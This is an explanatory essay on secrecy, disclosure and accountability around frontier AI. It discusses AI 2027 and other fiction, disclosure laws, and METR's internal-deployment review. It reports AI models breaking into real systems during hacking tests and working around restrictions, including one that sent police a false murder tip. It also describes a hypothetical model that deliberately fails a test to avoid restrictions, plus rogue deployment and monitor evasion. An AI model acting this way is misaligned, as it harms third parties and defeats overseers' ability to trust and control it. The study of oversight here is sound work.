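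Max Harms's novel *Red Heart* (November 2025) moves the secret project to China, where a government team is building an advanced AI called Yunna out of sight of the Chinese public and foreign governments. A spy is working among the researchers. In the novel by Harms, an AI safety researcher, Yunna's makers want it to be "corrigible", meaning that it should help the people in charge to understand, correct and shut it down. If that worked, it would remove much of the danger in the race ending of *AI 2027*. But it would make the character of the people in charge matter even more, since the AI would accept correction from bad leaders as well as good ones. American readers alarmed by a secret project in Beijing might ask whether one in California would be much better for everyone outside it.

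### Do good intentions make a secret group safe?

In most of these stories, a small group hides its work out of fear of a rival or of government interference. *AI 2040*, by contrast, is a story of openness. The stories differ more about how secrecy ends. A whistleblower exposes the project in *AI 2027*, and a president announces it in *Colossus*. In the stories about the Omegas and Kastner's chief executive, nobody reveals the secret in time.

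These stories differ most on whether the members' intentions matter. In Tegmark's opening story they matter a great deal, because the Omegas use almost unlimited power generously. They hardly matter in *Colossus*, where Forbin means well but can't correct a mistake in a machine he has made impossible to switch off. Kastner's chief executive begins with hopes much like those of the Omegas and, without any single decision causing the change, ends up thinking that he has a special destiny to lead humanity.

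Kokotajlo and colleagues take a position between these. They think character matters, since they describe their happier ending as depending partly on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. But they put more weight on involving many people, because a large group is more likely to include someone who will object, and on the members' fear that one of them might go to the press. That seems the most sensible of the three views. A secret group with good intentions can still make an error or lose control to a less scrupulous member, and outsiders could not help in either case.

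Outsiders would also struggle to tell a good group from a bad one. The Omegas and Kastner's chief executive both use a hidden AI to influence the news and politics while making people richer. A citizen in either story would see popular products, improving living standards and politicians who suddenly seemed more competent. The main difference is what the people behind the AI want, and they keep that secret.

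## What fiction can and cannot show

A story about a secret AI project can show that each event in a sequence could follow from the one before. It can test a policy, if the writer works out how everyone affected would react. It can also persuade people who would never read a technical report. A story that does one of these things well may do another badly.

*AI 2027* was also meant as a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, Kokotajlo said they had tried at each point to write what was most likely to happen next.

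### Why detail misleads

A coherent story is a good answer to someone who thinks an event is impossible. Kastner's story describes how a chief executive could corrupt his company's AI without his engineers noticing, so a sceptic who says this couldn't happen has to explain which step would fail. But the story doesn't show that the event is likely, because the author decides what every character notices.

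Adding detail to a prediction can't make it more likely to come true, but it often makes it more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They questioned people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's estimates were typically about three times as high, presumably because an invasion supplied a reason for the break.

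The effect grows with the length of the story. Suppose a plot has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader who finds every step convincing may still think the ending is probable.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he talked about advanced AI, people often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treated the films like historical cases, as if a nuclear war had happened on some other planet, even though they didn't believe them. Yudkowsky wrote that a forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, but a novelist has to decide whether the hero is holding a sword or a crowbar. He also thought that starting from a film narrows the discussion, because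 people argue about whether the future will be like *The Matrix* before they have considered what else might happen.

Writers also choose events that make good plots. A hidden project with a leak and a showdown is more exciting than a company that announces its plans and gets a permit, so the number of stories about secret AI projects doesn't indicate how common or dangerous real ones are.

### A family of futures

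Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts that many of its details are unlikely. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the story's AI acquires. Any other precise guess would have been unlikely too. He and his colleagues tried to get the main points right, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. On this view, the story represents many possible futures that share its main points but differ in their details.

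This is a fair reply. If six of the ten steps in the example make no difference to the ending, only the other four have to happen, and the chance of that is about 41 per cent. But readers need to know which four matter, and a story seldom makes this clear.

Lifland also explains why a forecaster shouldn't just pick the most likely event each month. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. Leaving it out is the best guess for each month, but over three years it has a 67 per cent chance of happening at least once. A story built only from best guesses would therefore be too calm. He thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more strange events, although that would have given critics more to mock.

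The date in the title caused the most confusion. When the story came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but he thought there was an even chance it would come after 2028. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In the AXRP interview, Lifland put Kokotajlo's median for AGI at about 2030 and his own at about 2035. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expected superintelligence before 2030.

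The best reasons to take the forecast seriously come from outside the story. One is the research papers published with it, which many readers missed, according to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Another is a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports, although the controls came about two years earlier than he expected. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that, according to Alexander, had not appeared by April 2025. This record is good evidence of his judgement about technology, but weaker evidence that he can predict how a secret committee would vote.

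### Testing a policy

Even an improbable story can expose a bad plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a plan for advanced AI try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the story could gain by behaving differently. The group calls this "scenario scrutiny". If the writer can't produce such a story, the plan is probably flawed, but producing one is only a minimum test.

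The group applies the test to the popular goal of beating China to AGI. If America won by a year, China would start an emergency programme of its own, and the plan includes nothing for America to do with that year. Laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause might prevent some careless releases, but they would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision about Agent-4 when a Chinese rival is close behind.

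The group also changed its own plans. In *AI 2040*, its July 2026 sequel, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that under this plan AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". While drafting the story, the writers realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. But after publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret a plot in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is more likely to come first, and would make a deal easier.

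Scenario scrutiny works well for rules about secrecy, which often fail because of a loophole like the one in OpenBrain's agreement with the British government in *AI 2027*. People drafting real agreements can learn from that example even if nothing else in the scenario comes true.

A writer's failure to make a plan work is harder to interpret. Lifland says he and his colleagues tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a few months, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. Such an outcome may be very unlikely, or they may just not have thought of the right route to it.

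A detailed story can also make its writers overconfident, because people tend to judge an event more likely once they can easily picture it. The AI Futures Project considers this perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Brookings (2020) warns that planners are more likely to cling to a poor first estimate when they use only one scenario. Britain's Government Office for Science therefore wrote five for *AI Scenarios 2030*. It combined six major uncertainties in different ways and left out any action by the British government, so that officials could test a policy against each scenario. A disclosure rule that helps in all five is safer than one that helps only if OpenBrain is racing China.

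### How much stories persuade

Lifland and his colleagues also chose a story because they thought it would make the danger feel more real than an abstract argument. Experiments give this some support. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, the audience's attitudes moved towards the story's message by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Beliefs moved by 0.32 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.21. The effects were about as large after a delay, but tended to be smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories and online.

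Only 14 of the 77 comparisons tested stories against other messages with the same content, and these showed no statistically significant difference. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that more people choose to watch them. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 earlier reviews and found mixed evidence on whether stories persuade better than statistics. Environmental risks are perhaps closer to the risks of AI than the health and prejudice topics that dominate this research. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories about environmental risks made people see more risk and increased their intention to act.

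A story about a secret plot may not make people more suspicious of real institutions. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed Belgian volunteers an episode of *The X-Files* in which an elite plots world domination and the government kills inconvenient witnesses. Some answered questions about conspiracies before watching and others afterwards. The episode did not increase belief in conspiracies, either among the first 78 participants or in a repeat with 166. The samples were small, but *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* (2026) reports a similar result for a film. It also notes that Oliver Stone's *JFK*, about a real assassination, did affect viewers' beliefs, and suggests that a basis in fact may explain the difference. If so, *AI 2027*, with its footnotes and charts, could persuade more people than an obvious fantasy.

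Making a danger feel closer may not change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had some people spend about six minutes writing, with an AI's help, about how a particular event would affect their own lives, while others read a story by an expert. In an experiment with 894 people on cyberattacks against satellites, the personal stories made the danger feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.38 standard deviations, and raised support for protective policies by 0.54. In another experiment, with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding, the danger felt closer by almost the same amount, but support for funding rose by only 0.16. The gain over people who had written about something unrelated was not statistically significant.

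Stories about extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue that the public is more concerned about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they have practical experience with such messages but also an interest in what the study finds.

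### A film and a president, a scenario and a vice-president

A story can sometimes influence policy by reaching one person. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David that June. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers.

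The directive and its date are public record, but its text does not mention the film, so the link between them depends on Kaplan's account of what people said and did. The evidence from Congress is clearer, because a 1984 House committee report on computer crime cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines.

The film was unusually well informed because its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned about such break-ins since 1967. It brought an expert's neglected warning to the president, and Vessey's staff then checked whether it was true. But the film did not determine the remedy. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, a leading role in protecting civilian computers as well as military ones. Many in Congress objected, and the Computer Security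 Act of 1987 gave much of that role to a civilian agency.

Vice-President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. There is much less evidence that it changed his mind. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some readers were encouraged that he took the idea seriously, while others thought he had learned mainly that America must win the race. Nobody can tell which of them is right without knowing what he believed before he read it.

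### The critics of *AI 2027*

The story attracted far more attention than Lifland had expected, most of it favourable. He was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though he and his colleagues had offered prizes for them. A blogger called titotal criticised the mathematical model behind the dates. Lifland accepts some of the criticisms, and he and his colleagues adjusted the model, but he rejects titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value.

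Other critics complain that *AI 2027* flatters the companies it warns about. OpenBrain becomes the most important organisation in the world within a few years, which is the kind of success an AI company might promise its investors. In the slowdown ending, the government makes OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their computing power. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, and only the American one is ever safe. *Review: AI 2027*, from Inference Magazine, recommends reading the story both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI companies' own intellectual world.

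Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that they were predicting, not recommending, and Kokotajlo had broken publicly with OpenAI in 2024. That is a good answer to suspicion about their motives, but an investor or a general could still read the story as a reason to back the leading company. Still, the story makes the companies look more powerful than wise, since OpenBrain's leaders ignore a warning from their own staff and nearly everyone dies in one ending.

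*AI 2027* has a single leading company, which also affects what the story can teach about secrecy. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and gave it a clear lead over its competitors. That lead allows 250 people to hold the whole secret and one committee's vote to decide what happens. If three companies were level, each would have its own secrets, and employees who changed jobs would carry some of them to rivals. Stopping one company would not stop the others, so an oversight committee that could have saved the world in *AI 2027* might achieve much less.

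Critics also complain that stories about secret villains draw attention away from harm that companies do openly. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a long-running criticism that dramatic accounts of AI are too speculative, hide political motives and distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. They worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce their concern about the immediate harms.

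This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. But the experiments used headlines, not stories with villains, and did not measure how legislators or journalists divide their time. A legislator who has learned about AI from thrillers may assume that exposing a secret solves most of the problem. In *AI 2027*, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil by late 2026, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. Nobody has hidden the cause from them, so more disclosure would not restore their jobs.

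## What AI developers and governments disclose

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain can hide its best model from the British government without breaking their agreement, because the agreement covers only released models. The rules for real companies often have a similar gap. Developers publish a good deal about the models they sell, but outsiders usually don't learn about models used internally unless the company chooses to disclose them.

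### Why internal deployment is a blind spot

Every new AI system exists inside the company that made it before anyone outside can use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, mostly from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that policymakers were concentrating on released systems and that this left a "serious blind spot".

Stix and colleagues expected the problem to grow because they thought AI companies might never release some of their most advanced systems. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that could do their work would be worth a great deal to the company that owned it. The company could use the model to build a better one and pull further ahead, whereas selling it would help rivals do the same. Stix and colleagues also wrote that it was plausible that companies used their internal systems with incomplete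 safeguards and little scrutiny, but that there was no public evidence either way.

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders learn about a model once a company releases it, because users report problems, researchers and rivals examine it, and journalists write about it. A model used only by employees gets none of this scrutiny, although it may be more dangerous than the version on sale. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Regulators get involved earlier in some other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people.

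Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses in American and European rules passed or proposed in 2025. The rules often don't make clear whether they cover internal use. Many also require an assessment at a fixed point, such as a release, while an internal system may change continuously and never have a release date. Finally, regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist. A bill in the US Congress, for example, would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

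The last weakness is the hardest to fix, because a regulator must suspect that a system exists before asking about it. Clearer definitions would help with the other two, but would not reveal a model that a company had kept secret.

### Will companies keep their best models to themselves?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the views of 25 people who work on AI, gathered in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or government intervention. In a broader count of the answers, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve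 systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves.

The most common reason interviewees gave for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, people said that computing power is limited, so a company that serves customers has less left for its own research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

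Financial pressure could also push companies to sell their models rather than keep them private. A startup founder argued that AI companies must raise billions of dollars a year and show investors growing revenue, which is hard to do with a model nobody can buy. A company might get around this by keeping its stronger model private and selling a smaller, cheaper one trained on the stronger model's answers, much as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini.

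Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, too few to show what the whole field thinks. They found many of the 25 through personal contacts or published work on self-improving AI. The interviews are better evidence of why a company would keep secrets than of how likely it is to do so.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of companies that volunteered information about models they use internally. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed test results that showed a large jump in hacking ability. It also said that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development and reported being about four times as productive with a preview version. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug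 the training of new versions.

Outsiders learned something important from these disclosures that they could not have found out for themselves. But each company chose what to reveal and when. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may hesitate to say how much its AI does without supervision, partly because the answer could attract regulators' attention. That motive is understandable, but it is also a good reason not to let the company decide what to disclose.

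### What the laws require

California was the first American state to pass a broad law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

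Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it handles catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page now links to a secure portal for the summaries.

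The law exempts the summaries of companies' risk assessments for internal models from public records requests, and only officials who need the information may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists this change among several others. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

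New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar but isn't yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires the same quarterly summaries of internal risks. Developers must send them to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and can use a different schedule only if the office agrees. The summaries are also exempt from public records requests. Developers have to register with the office and name their main owners, so the office will know which companies should be reporting. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

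In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. A code of practice published in July sets out how companies that sign it can comply. It asks for a report on each of the most powerful models, describing how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and test other models. The code is more specific on this point than either American law. The report goes privately to regulators. Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report is due when a company puts a model on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is the company's general safety framework. The company also decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

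There is a reasonable case for this confidentiality. An assessment may describe a weakness in a company's security or reveal a new line of research, and a spy or rival could use either. Legislators also created the arrangement in public, so it meets part of Thompson's standard for democratic secrecy.

The greater difficulty is that officials have little to compare a company's own summary with. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what information about internal deployments the company should disclose. Kwon and Casper found that neither American law provides for independent verification. Both laws also refer to models that a company uses "extensively" inside the organisation, without defining the word. A false statement can bring a $1 million fine, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a company large enough to be required to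 submit these reports.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's general approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may be the wrong ones, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that can guide later laws. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure. So far, however, the law has done more to build trust than to verify what companies disclose. In November 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) noted that developers write most of the required disclosures and that no California law makes them accept an audit. The next day, Newsom's government published recommendations that would require independent testing, but they are not yet law.

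Ordinary Californians will get a little more information from 2027, when the state's Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting annually on serious incidents. Its reports will combine information about the incidents without naming the companies. New York's reports will start in 2028.

### What four companies showed METR

METR, an outside non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, got a much closer look than any of these laws required. It studied the AI in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

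Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning these models write out before answering. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could reveal, and METR wrote the public report.

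METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months. It did not claim that any agents had started a rogue deployment.

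A proper assessment required access to more than the models on sale. The companies deserve credit for taking part, since the law did not require it. They also gave up the right to approve METR's reports, which they had held under some earlier agreements. This time they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

But METR says the exercise was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

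The companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a deletion only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that the report lost some interesting supporting details.

METR depends on good relations with the companies and says that this affected its decisions. It did not resist many of the deletions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusion. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so a legislator who reads the report will learn little about which company is the most careless.

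In Bovens's terms, METR could question the companies and judge their answers, but it had no power to impose consequences on them. The companies had some power over METR, because any of them could refuse to take part next time. A reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR's frankness makes its published claims easier to trust, but readers still can't tell what information they are missing.

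### Asking about unlocked doors

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the exercise for METR, described its frustrations two months later in *Total research transparency would be nice*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered to the risk of misalignment, so its staff had to structure their argument before they knew the facts and then write questions to fit it.

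Questioning the companies worked for dangers that METR had already thought of. Cotra's team could ask whether any company had built models that reason in a private code instead of English, and all four companies said they had not. The team couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed a danger nobody had considered. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

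Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months afterwards, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the companies had removed their secrets and Cotra could talk to more people, those people quickly raised new considerations. The delay had kept out reviewers who did not share the group's assumptions.

In a smaller exercise with closer access, METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses. A questionnaire would probably have missed them, because Anthropic could not have described weaknesses it didn't know about. Even this exercise involved secrecy, and Cotra writes that Rein kept a "poker face" in meetings with his own manager throughout.

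Cotra would like outsiders to see almost everything a company's researchers can see, apart from the model weights and some private data. She accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Her account is strong evidence that METR's restrictions made it harder to find unexpected problems, but weaker evidence that companies should remove nearly all restrictions, since longer visits and more open questions might solve much of the problem with far smaller losses.

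### Break-ins and a false murder tip

Some of the most important disclosures of 2026 were about past failures. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that several of its models, including an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while it was testing their hacking skills before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had recently made a similar disclosure about its own models.

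In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had built a system that detects a model trying to escape from a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. It had also searched the records of other recent tests and found that models had exploited mistakes in how staff set up the test environments, but had not broken into anyone else's systems by doing so.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models. On 9 October, Anthropic published a longer account of what Claude had done on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

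The case that attracted the most attention began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it might have information and remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website did not contain one. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

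The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it. They then found that the website had marked it as spam and no detective had received it. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police's reminder that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

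Anthropic notified every government agency involved in the incidents it had found and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Without Anthropic's report, the police would probably never have known that an AI wrote the tip, so it would be unfair to judge the company more harshly than a competitor that had said nothing. The complaint about the delay is still fair, because a company that lets its AI act on strangers' websites should be able to find out what the AI did there in less than 81 days.

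California's incident reporting rules would probably not have helped. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. But only four kinds of event count as critical, and three of them require death, injury or the kind of catastrophe the law was written to prevent. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither a false tip that ended up in a spam folder nor a break-in that hurt nobody seems to fit any of these. While the bill was before the legislature, its supporters agreed to narrow some of these categories to incidents that cause harm.

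New York will use the same definition, with a deadline of 72 hours. Both deadlines begin only when the company learns of the incident, so they do not push companies to look for incidents. California's November recommendations would expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). For now, the public learns of a near miss mostly when a company investigates itself and decides to publish the result. A company that investigates carefully therefore seems more accident-prone than one that does not, which gives every developer a reason to investigate less.

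### What the White House disclosed

The federal government asked for less than the states did. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies went to the White House to sign the voluntary agreement that Austin criticised. The agreement was only "morally binding". Anyone may criticise a company that breaks it, but no court or agency can demand an explanation or impose a penalty for the breach.

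Officials had already arranged to see some models early. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Some of that secrecy is easy to defend. If government testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the exact questions and answers would be reckless. But the government could disclose its testing rules, including which dangers it tests for, who does the testing and what happens if a model fails, while keeping the results secret. Without knowing those rules, Congress and the public can't tell whether a released model passed a demanding test, an easy one or none at all.

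The framework also has the same weakness as OpenBrain's agreement with the British government. It gives officials access to a model shortly before release, so it does not clearly cover a model that a company keeps for its own research and never plans to release.

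## Ways to hold decision-makers to account

Suppose a company uses such a model only for its own research and tests how well the model can break into computer systems. The model does badly. Weeks later, a researcher reads the reasoning the model wrote during the test and finds that it failed on purpose because it expected a high score to lead to restrictions. The company's managers now know that the model misled its testers, but nobody outside the company does.

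Outsiders could find out in at least five ways, and each would put different people in a position to respond.

| | What outsiders learn | Who learns it | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | What the company writes about itself | Anyone | Often at release, or by a legal deadline | Criticise, vote, stop buying |
| Outside auditors | Internal records and test results, within agreed limits | The auditors, then perhaps a regulator or the public | Before release or continuously, if the company or the law allows it | Whatever a contract or law lets them do |
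| Closed legislative committee | Official and commercial secrets | A few legislators and cleared staff | At a briefing, or when they know what to ask | Issue subpoenas, cut budgets, propose laws |
| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony | The judge and both sides, sometimes the public | Usually after harm | Order a halt, damages or fines |
| Protected whistleblowing | What one insider knows | A manager, official or legislator | As soon as the insider decides to speak | Start an inquiry, if they have the authority |

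### Public disclosure

The company could probably stay silent without breaking federal law. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general American duty to report alarming behaviour that has not yet caused harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident that matters to investors within four business days, and every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, but neither rule covers a deceptive test result.

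California's law comes closer, since it counts some deception by a model as a critical safety incident. The definition, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible, because otherwise the developers who looked hardest for deception would have the most to report. It probably doesn't apply here, because the test was about hacking. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company makes that judgement first. Any report it filed would go to a state office, not to the public.

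Publication would let the most people examine the evidence, including researchers with no stake in the company. But later models trained on public text could also learn how testers caught this one. The company could avoid most of that risk by publishing the finding and sharing the detection method only with regulators and other developers.

### Outside auditors

Auditors with enough access could investigate without waiting for the company to come forward. They could read the model's reasoning, repeat the test and search the records of its ordinary work for similar behaviour. Those records matter because models are getting better at recognising tests. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake.

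Companies have started to allow closer inspection. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR has also published outside reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. But a company that disliked the results could refuse further inspections.

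An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this dependence matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked on some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because deception by an AI is much harder to measure than pollution, but the payment scheme would still be easy to copy. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a factory, whereas AI auditors have no comparable body to report to when a model is used only internally.

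### Closed legislative committees

A legislative committee that meets in private can hear things that an auditor could never publish, and its members must stand for election. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to regular information about nuclear weapons, but no committee has a similar right to information from AI companies. A committee could subpoena the company in the example, but its members would first have to suspect a problem.

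Secrecy can also leave legislators with knowledge they can't use. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on a secret National Security Agency surveillance programme. The rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and kept a copy of the letter.

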